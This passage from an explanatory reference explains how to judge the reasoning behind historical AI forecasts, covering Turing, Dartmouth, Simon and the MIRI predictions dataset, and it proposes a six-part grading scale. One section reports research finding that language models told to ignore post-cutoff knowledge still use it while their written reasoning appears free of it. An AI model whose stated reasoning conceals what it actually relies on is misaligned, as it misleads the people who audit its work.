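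The rest of the article also seems unreliable. Darrach describes following the robot down a corridor at the Stanford Research Institute and watching it push a ramp up to a platform to knock off a block. Bert Raphael, one of the project's leaders, said that the laboratory was changing computer systems during the visit and never demonstrated anything for Darrach, and that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach misspells the name of the robot, Shakey, and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". He also writes that the robot, suitably equipped, could explore the moon alone for months, though according to the historian Daniel Crevier it could barely navigate a straight corridor.

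None of this proves that Minsky was cautious in 1970. In an interview published in 1997, he said he had shared his colleague John McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. But the earliest version of McCarthy's remark that Muehlhauser could find dates from 1977. In a filmed interview, Minsky also recalled telling Stanley Kubrick, whom he advised on *2001*, that the computers of 2001 would speak well but understand little of what they said. Both recollections came decades later, so neither is good evidence of what he thought at the time.

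The quotation should be left off Minsky's record, but he did make other predictions. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime", and in 1967 he wrote that a generation would see the problem of AI substantially solved. Both statements are optimistic, but neither commits him to 1978. Later writers have often missed the dispute. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) cites Darrach's article as an example of a forecast that AI was just around the corner, without mentioning Minsky's denial. American Heritage reports that Minsky said in 1967 that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets", which looks like a garbled version of a line in *Life* from 1970.

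### Turing's imitation game

Turing's forecast was unusually precise, but later writers have described it less precisely. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with about 10⁹ bits of storage to play it so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questions.

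Armstrong and colleagues first summarize Turing's forecast as a 30% pass rate by 2000, which is fair but incomplete. Two pages later, in their list of prediction types, they describe it as a prediction that an AI "will pass the Turing test by 2000", which is a stronger claim. Turing's forecast allowed for interrogators being right 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning, well above the 50% they would get by guessing. A machine could therefore satisfy the forecast and still be identified in most of its games. Five minutes is also a short time in which to detect a machine, and a program that went undetected for that long need not be anywhere near human-level AI.

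The memory size is the detail that quotations of Turing's forecast most often drop, and it is the most useful one for judging his reasoning. A capacity of 10⁹ binary digits is about 125 megabytes, roughly the working memory of a new home computer in 2000. The hardware arrived about when Turing needed it, so late hardware can't excuse a miss. The figure also reveals his bridging assumption that a machine of that size would be big enough and the rest was a matter of programming. Whether the forecast was reasonable depends on what evidence Turing had for that assumption in 1950.

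### What a collection of predictions can show

Few people have time to do this for every forecast, so researchers have also collected predictions in bulk and looked for patterns. The best-known collection began at the Singularity Institute, an AI risk organization later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a timeline for a machine with human-comparable abilities.

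To compare the 95 predictions, Stuart Armstrong turned each into a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, Armstrong took the midpoint. If a forecaster predicted something a little below or above human level and gave no other date, Armstrong used that date unchanged. These rules are reasonable but can produce odd results. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a reworking of the collection, points out that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could end up fifty years apart, although the two speakers probably meant much the same thing.

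The reworked version instead records the latest year by which a forecaster thought human-level AI unlikely and the earliest year by which they thought it likely, where either can be inferred from their words. This can give odd results, since someone who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 is recorded as 3000. Still, the medians are 2033 and 2037, close to the 2030 given by Armstrong's rules. The choice of method affects individual forecasters' dates much more than the median.

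Who got into the collection is a bigger problem. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results, claims that weren't about general AI and repeat predictions that one person made within ten years, which left 65 after a few additions. Muehlhauser sorted these 65 into groups:

- 5 came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971.
- 18 came from a close-knit circle of futurists who formed in the 1990s, many of them on the same mailing lists.
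- 23 came from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012.
- 29, as he gives the figure, came from everyone else.

Those numbers add up to 75. Muehlhauser also writes that the first three groups make up about 70% of the total, and 46 out of 65 is 71%, so the last number should probably be 19.

The collection is a poor sample of what AI researchers have believed. MIRI paid for the search, one of MIRI's founders belonged to the futurist circle, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website that MIRI had created. Muehlhauser suspects that people with other contacts would have found quite different forecasts. The 18 futurists also talked to one another, so they don't count as 18 independent opinions. The collection has only three forecasts from between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Hans Moravec.

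The record of past predictions leaves out people who never made one. Most early AI publications don't mention how soon human-level AI might come, and Muehlhauser thinks researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it. Later evidence also suggests that public statements skew early. When AI Impacts compared them with surveys of similar people, about half the surveys gave later dates and the others roughly agreed, which suggests a difference on the order of a decade. Surveying everyone in the field would not entirely remove the problem, because people who expect AI soon may be more likely to go into AI. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* estimates that this kind of bias is on the scale of decades.

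### Is AI always twenty years away?

The collection is the main evidence for the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert ones, or 36% overall, put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. The predictions do cluster there, but nearly two thirds fell outside that range, and predictions fifty years apart were common.

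They also tested the idea that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, and found little support for it. Only 12 of 55 predictions placed AI's arrival within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts found practically no correlation between a forecaster's age and how many years away they predicted AI to be.

If AI were always twenty years away, the predicted wait should stay the same from one decade to the next. Predictions from before and after 2000 look alike, but most were made within twenty years of one another, so they can't show much about the long run. The six from before 1980 all gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. Those early forecasters seem to have been more optimistic than later ones, although AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*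 notes that respondents to a larger survey from the period were not. In more recent surveys, the predicted wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022, according to *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022).

Individual forecasters don't always predict twenty years either. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Eli Lifland lists past estimates of when artificial general intelligence would arrive, made by himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, his co-author on the AI 2027 scenario. He puts Kokotajlo's median in 2018 at 2070, which was 52 years away. Lifland's own median moved from 2032 in December 2024 to 2035 in November 2025, but both dates were no more than about ten years away when he gave them.

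Armstrong and Sotala's most worrying finding concerns 15 predictions that had already failed. The time between making the prediction and the date predicted was very similar in these and in the rest, which they took as a hint that newer forecasts might suffer from the same errors. But a prediction could only have failed by 2012 if its date had already passed, so a forecast made in 1970 for 2050 could not have been among the 15. Even without that problem, similar timelines might not reflect the same errors, because two people can both say "twenty years" for entirely different reasons.

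Published forecasts of human-level AI have disagreed widely, a sizeable minority of them gave a date about twenty years off, and the experts in this collection chose much the same dates as everyone else. This is a good reason to distrust a date given without an argument, but it doesn't show that AI researchers as a profession have always promised human-level AI in twenty years.

Even a forecaster who did say "twenty years" every year would not necessarily be reasoning badly. Armstrong and Sotala mention a self-serving reason to say it, which is that twenty years is soon enough to make one's work seem important and late enough to avoid being proved wrong in mid-career. But they also distinguish progress that comes from steady work from progress that needs a new insight, which is much harder to date. Their example of the latter was the Riemann hypothesis, which was unsolved when they wrote.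 Suppose someone thinks human-level AI needs one such insight, with a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after twenty years is 0.966²⁰, or about 50%, so their median forecast should be twenty years away, every year until the insight comes.

The long wait should still affect what that person believes. If the 3.4% had been right in 1956, the chance of reaching 2016 without the insight would have been one in eight. Someone who repeated the same estimate in 2016 should have explained to readers why they hadn't lowered it.

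## Reconstructing the evidence of the time and grading the reasoning

After establishing what a forecaster claimed, a reader can work out what the forecaster could have known by fixing a cut-off date, collecting the evidence from before it, and deciding whose knowledge counts. It is best to follow that order and grade the argument last, because a grader who already has a verdict in mind can easily make the earlier choices in a way that supports it.

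### The cut-off date and the evidence file

The cut-off date is the last day on which the forecaster could have changed the text. The Dartmouth proposal's cut-off date falls in 1955, although the workshop took place in 1956. The theorem-proving program that Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw first ran on a computer in 1956 therefore can't count as evidence for the proposal. A forecast gets a new cut-off date each time someone repeats it. Simon reprinted his 1960 forecast in 1965, and that decision deserves its own grade, based on five more years of results.

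The evidence file lists, with dates, what people knew, tried and disputed before the cut-off. It needs six kinds of entry. The examples below are for the Dartmouth proposal, and all but the last come from Armstrong and colleagues.

| Kind of evidence | What to record | An entry for 1955 |
|---|---|---|
| Working systems | What machines did, and on how large a problem | Computers did complicated mathematics that had taken highly skilled people |
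| Known failures | What people had tried and where it broke down | Searching through every possibility was too inefficient |
| Hardware | Speed, memory and cost | The IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory |
| Theory | Results that made the goal look nearer or further away | Logic and information theory had advanced quickly |
| Published dissent | Objections in print | Philosophers had long described how complex the mind is |
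| Comparable past cases | How similar efforts turned out | The Manhattan Project |

Some entries mean little until the grader compares them with something else. The IBM 701, for instance, had about 1/13,600 of the memory that Turing had thought his imitation game would need.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project comes from a reader's comment on Armstrong's *AI prediction case study 1*. The reader argued that the Dartmouth proposal, with its ten people and two months, was more like a project estimate than an ordinary prediction, so it should be compared with other ambitious research projects. That is a good idea, but another of the reader's examples, Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, began in the 1980s. It should be part of the evidence for judging a forecast made today, but not one made in 1955. Evidence for a 1955 forecast also has to exclude Moravec's paradox, the observation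 that seeing and moving, which people find easy, are often harder for computers than things people find difficult. According to Armstrong and colleagues, nobody had realized this in 1955. It is so familiar now that readers have to make an effort to leave it out.

The file will also be biased, because researchers publish successes more readily than dead ends and libraries keep what later readers want. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Owain Evans calls this "a shadow of the future on past data". He was discussing text for training AI, but the point applies equally to archives. Including funding reviews, conference discussions and papers on abandoned methods, rather than only papers that are still famous, can correct some of this bias.

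### Whose knowledge counts

A grader can judge a forecast against what the forecaster personally knew, what the field knew, or what a diligent outsider could have found, and the choice can change the verdict.

A discouraging American report on machine translation came out in 1966. Suppose that a few months later, a chess programmer who hadn't read it watched a program translate some well-chosen sentences and gave fluent machine translation an 80% chance by 1972. Given what the programmer knew, 80% was a little high but understandable. The forecast was unreasonable by the field's standard, because translation researchers knew better, and by the outsider's standard, because anyone with access to a good library could have read the report.

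Judging a forecast by what the forecaster knew can be stricter than judging it by what the field or an outsider knew. If a member of a translation project knew from unpublished tests that its program failed on almost every new text, but still predicted success within five years, the forecast would be unreasonable only by the forecaster's own knowledge. Neither the field nor an outsider could have seen the problem.

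The right standard depends on what the grader wants to find out. The judges in *Sherrod v. Berry* considered what the police officer himself knew because they had to decide whether he had acted wrongly. The outsider's standard is better for deciding whether a government should have believed a forecast, since officials could act only on what they could find. The field's standard works best for most old AI forecasts. Published papers record what the field knew far better than what one person knew, and people who publish forecasts about AI usually present themselves as knowing what the field knows.

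The grader still has to decide who belonged to the field. In 1965 it might mean a few dozen people writing programs, or also include linguists, neuroscientists and philosophers, who knew different things about language and the brain. The wider definition makes early optimism look worse. Either definition is defensible, as long as the grader chooses it before reading the forecast and applies it to both optimists and sceptics.

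### Guards against hindsight

Warning people about hindsight bias does little, so safeguards have to change how graders work. One safeguard is to have the grader argue for the outcome that did not happen. Before grading Simon's 1960 forecast, a grader would use only the evidence file to write the best case anyone could have made that year that machines would do all human work by 1980. For a forecast that came true, the grader would write the best case that it would fail. Hal Arkes and colleagues tested a similar method in *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (1988) and found that neuropsychologists showed less of the bias if they first gave a reason for each possible diagnosis, including the wrong ones.

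A better guard against hindsight is a grader who doesn't know the result, but few are available for famous forecasts, since most people know that machines did not replace human workers by 1980. Such graders are easier to find for narrow and forgotten predictions. Someone who has never read about the history of computer draughts can judge a 1958 forecast about it quite fairly. Two people can also split the work, with one compiling the file and the other grading from it, though the compiler may reveal the result through what they include. Forecasts that haven't yet come due need no such arrangement, because a grade recorded now is free of hindsight.

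An answer key written after the event can introduce hindsight even when the person or machine being graded doesn't know the outcome. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a test of how well AI systems reason about future events, blocks the systems from reading anything dated after the forecast, but then compares their reasoning with a map of causes built after the event. *WorldReasoner* acknowledges that agreement with the map doesn't prove the reasoning was valid. A forecaster who gave proper weight to a danger that didn't materialize would lose marks, so the test still indirectly judges reasoning by the outcome.

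Hiding the author's name guards against a different bias, the halo effect, in which admiration for a person raises our opinion of everything they say. If the name can't be hidden, Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that someone else wrote the prediction, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber. The grade should stay the same. They recommend this for forecasters without expertise, whose predictions have to be judged on their arguments alone. With experts, ignoring the name discards useful information, because years of work on a problem are some evidence that a person's unexplained judgement is sound. It makes sense to grade the argument without the name, then look at the name and record separately how much the author's experience adds.

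### Language models that stop at a date

A language model trained only on old text could in principle stand in for Fischhoff's "Before" group, the students who never learned how the war ended. Evans proposed building such "vintage" models. For example, he suggested training one on data up to 2019 and testing how well it forecast the next five years, including the course of the pandemic once early evidence had come in.

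Researchers have since built quite a few such models. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists earlier families of models with cut-offs between 1913 and 1946, and others with a model for each year from 1999 to 2024. One of the largest models is talkie, by Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). It has 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text published before 1931.

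Talkie's makers took descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events from a *New York Times* feature and measured how improbable the model rated each one. The improbability rose for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. They also showed the model a few computer programs, which did not exist in 1930, and it wrote some very simple new ones. In *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had 240 people talk to either talkie or a current model and predict that model's moral judgements. Those who talked to talkie became less inclined to believe that people in the past were more moral. Yakura and colleagues add that such conversations can't establish what people in 1930 believed.

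A language model's measured surprise at an event is an imperfect guide to how foreseeable the event was, because it partly reflects the style of the description. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM, which has a cut-off of 1913, and gave it a common-sense test in modern English and again in the prose of the 1800s. The older style raised its score from 36.2% to 40.0% and lowered a modern model's score from 66.2% to 54.0%. An old model may therefore find an event surprising because of how it was worded. Models also aren't good at impersonating people of the time. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 866 questions from texts of 1831 to 1930 and found that no model, old or new, gave fully persuasive answers in its own words.

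Later text also gets into the training data. When asked who was president in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed some New Deal laws, and it had also learned details about the Second World War and the division of Germany. Some documents carry the wrong date, and some old books have modern introductions or footnotes. Modern scanning software can insert modern facts while transcribing a page. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps and web addresses, yet their model could still answer a question about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced this to libraries dating a journal by the year it began, which can give a volume from the 1960s a date before 1913. Training a model to converse can also introduce modern influences, because developers often use a current model as teacher or judge. After this training, an earlier version of talkie wrote its answers as listicles.

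Luo and colleagues measured the leaks by questioning several models on 1,744 events. Talkie gave informative answers for 0.9% of the events after its cut-off, or roughly nine out of 1,025, and for only 53.3% of the events before it, which its training data was supposed to cover. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate as earlier ones, about 1.7% of the later events had leaked into its training data. Failing to find a leak doesn't prove there is none, because a different prompt may reveal it, as *The Memorization Problem* (2025) points out.

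An easier alternative is to tell a current model to ignore everything after a given date, but this works about as badly as it did for Fischhoff's students. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions, some settled before the models' training data ended and some afterwards. The models did much better on the earlier questions, and telling them to use only what was known before 2023 removed just 48% of the difference. Harder later questions are unlikely to explain the whole difference. On the same questions from late 2024, a model whose training data ran to about the end of that year had a lower average squared error (0.136) than one whose data stopped in September (0.204), though the two did about equally well on questions that neither had seen answered. The models' use of later knowledge was hard to detect in their written reasoning,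 which auditors found free of later facts about 98% of the time. A chatbot's assurance that it is judging a 1965 forecast from the standpoint of 1965 is therefore very weak evidence that it is doing so.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that even a search limited by date can leak later information, because web pages change after publication and it is hard to establish when. *Hindcast* (2026) avoids this by using a fixed archive of Reddit posts, from which a model can retrieve only those written before each question's date. Human graders can avoid later information too by working from scans of dated originals rather than later editions.

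No suitable model seems to exist yet for the forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s. The training text for talkie stops at 1930 because the American public domain ended there, and the models with later cut-offs are small or cover only recent decades. Even a model trained on text up to 1965 would reflect everything in that text, most of it by people who had never thought about AI, so a grader would still have to assemble the evidence file by hand.

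### A six-part grade

There is no standard scale for grading the reasoning behind a forecast, so this reference uses its own, which gives 0 to 2 points for each of six features. Nobody has tested whether independent graders agree on the scores, so a difference of one or two points between forecasts shouldn't count for much.

| Feature | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable claim | Nothing would count as a miss | The event or the date is vague | Event, date and conditions are clear |
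| Relevant evidence | None, or only the author's standing | Evidence about an easier or different task | Evidence about the task itself and how similar cases went |
| Stated bridging assumption | The reader has to guess it | Stated without support | Stated, with reasons to believe it |
| Answer to critics | Ignores objections already in print | Mentions or dismisses them | Answers the strongest one |
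| Proportionate confidence | Far from what the evidence supports | Somewhat too high or too low | About right |
| Revision when evidence changes | Repeats the claim regardless | Revises late or without explanation | Revises promptly and explains why |

If a forecaster never returned to the subject, the last row doesn't apply and the grade is out of ten. The scores in each row are more informative than the total, because a forecast that scores 0 for confidence was unreasonable however well it scored in the other rows.

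The bridging assumption is usually the hardest row to score, because forecasters often don't realize they are making one. Armstrong and colleagues allow the reader to supply it, provided the aim is to find where people disagree. For example, J. R. Lucas's argument that AI is impossible relies on the assumption that a real program running on a real machine must behave like a perfect formal system, which immediately proves everything that follows from its axioms, and not like a fallible person. A critic needs to attack this assumption, though Lucas may have been right about it.

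For forecasts that extend a historical pattern, Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that history had gone slightly differently. The economist Robin Hanson has used the timing of earlier economic revolutions, such as farming and industry, to predict another, perhaps brought about by AI. If Europe had lacked large coal reserves, the industrial revolution might have come much later, and the same method would have given a different date. The forecast therefore assumes that the timing of past revolutions was not an accident, and a grader would want to see a reason for that assumption.

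### Do these features go with accuracy?

Grading reasoning this way is useful only if forecasters who score well also tend to be right more often. The evidence is encouraging for about four of the six features, but almost all of it comes from short-term forecasts in politics and economics.

The kind of task sets a limit on how well anyone can do. Armstrong and colleagues reprint a table by the psychologist James Shanteau of the conditions under which experts perform well or badly:

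| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| What they are judging stays the same | It keeps changing |
| They judge things | They judge behaviour |
| They agree about what they are looking at | They disagree about it |
| The problem is fairly predictable | It is less predictable |
| People expect some errors | People expect hardly any |
| The task comes up repeatedly | It is a one-off |
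| They find out how they did | They don't |
| Objective analysis is possible | They have only their own impressions |
| They can break the problem into parts | They can't |
| Decision aids are common | Such aids are rare |

Forecasts of when AI will arrive have only one clear advantage on this list, which is that people expect some errors. Having only one is a reason for low confidence in any such date, whoever gives it. But a forecaster can improve a forecast by breaking the problem into parts, and stating its assumptions separately is a start.

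For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock followed 284 experts who gave probabilities for political and economic events over nearly two decades. On average they did worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Their style of thinking predicted accuracy better than their politics or qualifications did. Tetlock called those who explained most things with one big theory hedgehogs, and those who drew on many ideas and doubted all of them foxes. Foxes were better calibrated. He also asked experts beforehand how much particular events should change their minds, then checked afterward how much they had changed. Hedgehogs fell further short of what they had said than foxes did. These findings support the rows on confidence and revision.

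Tetlock had grouped his experts mainly by questionnaire. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) looked at what forecasters wrote. Their material came from tournaments that an American intelligence research agency ran between 2010 and 2020. They took each person's first explanation on each question, kept only people who had answered at least ten questions, and had software score the text.

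The most accurate forecasters more often compared the case with similar past ones. When asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile in the summer of 2019, one forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, while another noted that the last known launch of that kind had been in 2017. More accurate forecasters tended to give explanations like the second. They also wrote more about the past and did more to weigh opposing views. Karvetski and colleagues call this using more "howevers", as distinct from "moreovers", which add reasons on one side and which they expected to accompany overconfidence. Training and teamwork, which improve accuracy, also made people's explanations more like those of the best forecasters. This makes it less likely that the style merely reflects intelligence, though it doesn't prove that writing this way makes anyone more accurate.

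So there is direct support for using comparable cases and for engaging with critics. The case for making a checkable claim and stating a bridging assumption is mostly logical, since nobody can test a forecast without the claim or locate its error without the assumption. The bigger weakness is that the tournament questions ran for at most about a year, while forecasts of human-level AI run for decades. Some skill does seem to survive over longer periods. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, analysed 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 and found that specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons. But that finding is about the forecasters' expertise and doesn't test how they argued.

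*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports a ten-month experiment with more than a thousand forecasters and up to 137 questions each. The forecasters were randomly assigned to be held accountable for their accuracy, for how well they followed guidelines for good forecasting, for both, or for neither. All the accountable groups beat the control group. Forecasters accountable for accuracy were more accurate than those accountable for method, and their lead grew over time. This seems at first to count against grading the process at all, but those accountable for method were better at sharing knowledge that improved other people's forecasts.

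These results are about how to motivate forecasters who get regular feedback, and grading Simon's 1960 forecast can't change how he made it. But they do suggest a risk in grading living forecasters. Chang and colleagues note that people who are held accountable for their method tend to stick to standard practice, partly because it gives them an excuse when they are wrong. Forecasters who know the six rows can learn to write for a higher grade, for example by adding a paragraph on objections that didn't affect their thinking. Simon and his contemporaries had never seen the scale, so this is less of a risk with their texts than with anything published after such scales become common.

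### The Iraqi weapons estimate

Intelligence analysts have faced the same problem. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was continuing its weapons programmes. After the 2003 invasion, searchers found no stockpiles, and official inquiries concluded that the analysis was poor.

The political scientist Robert Jervis (2006), in *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures*, agreed that the estimate was wrong but thought the inquiries had relied too heavily on the outcome. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, hidden a biological programme from inspectors until 1995 and obstructed inspections for years. Someone weighing this record in 2002 could sensibly conclude that Iraq probably still had such weapons. Jervis thought better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but probably would not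 have reversed their conclusion.

The six-part grade gives a similar result. The claim was checkable, so it earns 2 points. The evidence earns 1, because the history was solid but much of the recent information was thin, including reports of mobile weapons laboratories that relied heavily on one defector. The bridging assumption was that a government that had hidden weapons before, and still behaved as if it had something to hide, was hiding them again. This assumption was largely unstated in the estimate, so it earns 0. The estimate included dissents from the State Department's intelligence bureau, which doubted the nuclear claims, and from the Energy Department, which disagreed about the purpose of some aluminium tubes. These dissents had little effect on the main conclusions, so the answer to critics earns 1. The evidence did not justify high confidence, so the confidence level earns 0.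 Inspectors returned in November 2002 and carried out hundreds of inspections without finding stockpiles, but the agencies stood by their estimate, which earns 0.

That makes 4 out of 12. "Iraq probably has chemical weapons" would have been reasonable in October 2002, but the agencies' high confidence was not. A judge who considered only the outcome would reject both.

One spectacular failure is also weak evidence of how analysts usually perform. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* examined 2,013 forecasts from intelligence reports that used words such as "likely", converted the words into numbers, and found very good calibration, with some underconfidence. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, argue that agencies get blamed both for threats they miss and for threats that turn out not to exist, even when nobody could have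 predicted the outcome. An agency that responds to each scandal by warning more after a missed threat, or less after a false alarm, will not become any more accurate.

### Excuses and shared opinions

Critics can fairly worry that process evaluation excuses every failed forecast, since almost any forecaster can find some evidence from the time that supported them, and a sympathetic grader will find more. But the Iraq example shows that a failed forecast can get a poor grade even when its basic conclusion was plausible. A successful forecast can get one too, as in the case of Ben, who caught his plane only because it was late.

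Outcomes also provide a check on the graders. If someone grades fifty old forecasts without knowing how they turned out, the high-graded ones should come true more often than low-graded ones with the same stated confidence. If they don't, either the scale or the grader is unreliable. This check can't settle any single case, but it does test the grading as a whole against results. When many forecasts fail at the same bridging assumption, graders add those failures to the evidence file for later forecasts.

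Graders' preference for arguments they already agree with is harder to deal with. A grader who expects AI to be dangerous may call a 1965 warning well argued and a dismissal from the same year complacent, even though both rest on much the same evidence. People even choose whether to judge by process or outcome according to the result they want. Tetlock, Vieider and colleagues (2013) asked working managers whether they would hold employees accountable for process or outcomes. When the researchers named no policy area, conservatives preferred outcomes and liberals preferred process. The split widened for public schools and reversed for affirmative action.

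Fixing the cut-off date, the standard and the boundaries of the field in advance removes some of this freedom. A grader can also reverse a forecast's conclusion while keeping the form of its argument. A grader who accepts "programs have improved quickly on small problems, so they will soon handle large ones" should also consider "programs have stalled on large problems, so they never will". In each case the forecaster extends a recent trend without saying why it should continue, so the bridging assumption should get the same score.

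The best protection against bias is probably to have an optimist and a sceptic grade the same forecast separately and publish both sets of scores. A one-point difference on how well the author answered critics matters little. But if one gives 0 for confidence and the other gives 2, they disagree about what the evidence supported, and readers should see both arguments before accepting either grade.

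## The optimists, 1955 to 1970

Critics who cite the early failures of AI forecasting usually point to a few statements, the best known of which are the Dartmouth proposal, four predictions by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, a sentence by Marvin Minsky and a series of dates from the British mathematician I. J. Good. Simon, Newell, Minsky and Good all expected machines that came decades late, if at all, while the Dartmouth proposal may not have failed. The reasoning behind these statements varied in quality much more than their outcomes did.

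### The Dartmouth proposal

In August 1955, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues wrote *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* to request money to bring ten people together for two months the following summer. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. Their forecast was much narrower. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems if well-chosen scientists spent a summer working on them together.

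The planned group never worked together for the summer, according to John McCarthy's recollections in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987). The Rockefeller Foundation gave only $7,500 of the $15,000 requested, and the money didn't come until December, when most of the people he wanted already had summer plans. Some of those invited never came, and almost all the others stayed for short periods that didn't all overlap. "There was no real joint work," McCarthy wrote. He wrote from memory without checking documents, but he had no obvious motive to make his own workshop sound worse than it was.

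Strictly speaking, then, nobody tested the forecast, but the summer did lead to some results. Minsky suggested that a program could use a diagram to guide its reasoning in geometry, and by 1959 Herbert Gelernter at IBM had a program that proved geometry theorems. McCarthy borrowed the idea of storing symbols in lists from Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw, which led him to the programming language Lisp. He called the direct scientific result "meager", though perhaps no more so than that of many conferences. One could count the geometry program as a significant advance, though it took three years rather than a summer.

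McCarthy had hoped for more from the workshop than he wrote in the proposal. Muehlhauser cites a report that in 2006 McCarthy said the workshop fell short of his expectations mainly because AI was harder than the field's founders had thought.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the Dartmouth predictions were "very wrong" but would have seemed the most reliable available in 1955. The four Dartmouth authors had designed computers, built learning machines or founded branches of theory, so they knew from experience what computers could do. They had often taken a complicated problem, made a simple model of it and improved the model until it was useful. They seem to have assumed that the same method would work for intelligence. Armstrong and colleagues fault the four only for leaving out their uncertainty. It was just as plausible in 1955 that formal methods had solved the easiest problems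 first and that progress would now slow down. Armstrong and colleagues write that the project would have seemed ideal with a few more qualifiers about which parts might prove hard.

That criticism seems too harsh, because the proposal contains several qualifiers. McCarthy and colleagues admitted that nobody had precisely formulated their idea about language or worked out any examples. They reported only partial results on networks of artificial neurons and called their explanation of creativity "clearly incomplete". Armstrong and colleagues also count every task on the list as a failed prediction, although the proposal promised only to attempt them. By their own rule of looking for the most reasonable claim that could turn out false, they should have treated the claim about a significant advance as the forecast.

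The weakest part of the proposal is its claim about hardware. It says that existing computers might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but that the main obstacle is people's inability to write good enough programs. Armstrong and colleagues point out that, given how little memory the IBM 701 had, this amounts to assuming that most of the brain's processing is wasted. The proposal gives no reason to believe this, though nobody could have disproved it in 1955.

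It was reasonable at the time to expect ten able people to make progress on at least one of several new problems, some of which had already yielded partial results. The forecast still scores only 5 out of 10, mostly because a five-page funding request had little room for evidence and no room to discuss critics' objections.

### Simon and Newell's four predictions

On 14 November 1957, Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Simon and Newell (1958) published the address jointly as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Operations research, which uses mathematics to plan things like production, had so far dealt with problems that could be stated in numbers and solved by a known procedure. Most important decisions don't fit that description. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy has to find words rather than numbers, and nobody has a formula for the quality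 of a school system. Simon told his audience that computers were starting to handle such problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but don't guarantee a solution. He then made four predictions for the next ten years.

| Prediction for 1967 | What programs could do in 1957 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules exclude it | Several knew the rudiments of chess | A computer beat the world champion in 1997 |
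| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | One found proofs of theorems in logic | None by 1967; in November 2026, as Williams reported, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with the AI model Claude |
| A computer will write music that critics credit with considerable aesthetic value | One composed counterpoint that a judge found interesting | No general acceptance by 1967, but the claim is too vague to score firmly |
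| Most theories in psychology will be programs, or statements about the characteristics of programs | The logic program helped to predict how people solve such problems | Not by 1967; such theories spread after the late 1970s |

The blog Conversable Economist reprints much of the address but omits the last few words of the psychology prediction, ending it at "qualitative statements". Shortened this way, the prediction is only that theories will be either programs or statements in words, which could hardly fail.

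Simon's best evidence was the Logic Theorist, a program that he, Newell and Shaw had first run in 1956. It worked by trial and error, comparing what it had at each stage with the statement to be proved and choosing steps that reduced the difference. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* that its makers listed the program as co-author of a paper that the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected. Simon also mentioned a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one that designed small electric motors and one that played "a pretty fair game" of draughts. He warned his listeners that successful programs of this kind were "still very few".

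To predict a world chess champion from these programs, Simon had to assume that methods that worked on small problems would also work on much larger ones. He also said that in a "visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. For that, he had to assume that chess, logic and everything else people think about rely on the same basic processes. Many of his colleagues believed this. In a history that Muehlhauser quotes, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck write that the young AI researchers of the time were sure that whoever understood great chess would understand the core of human thought.

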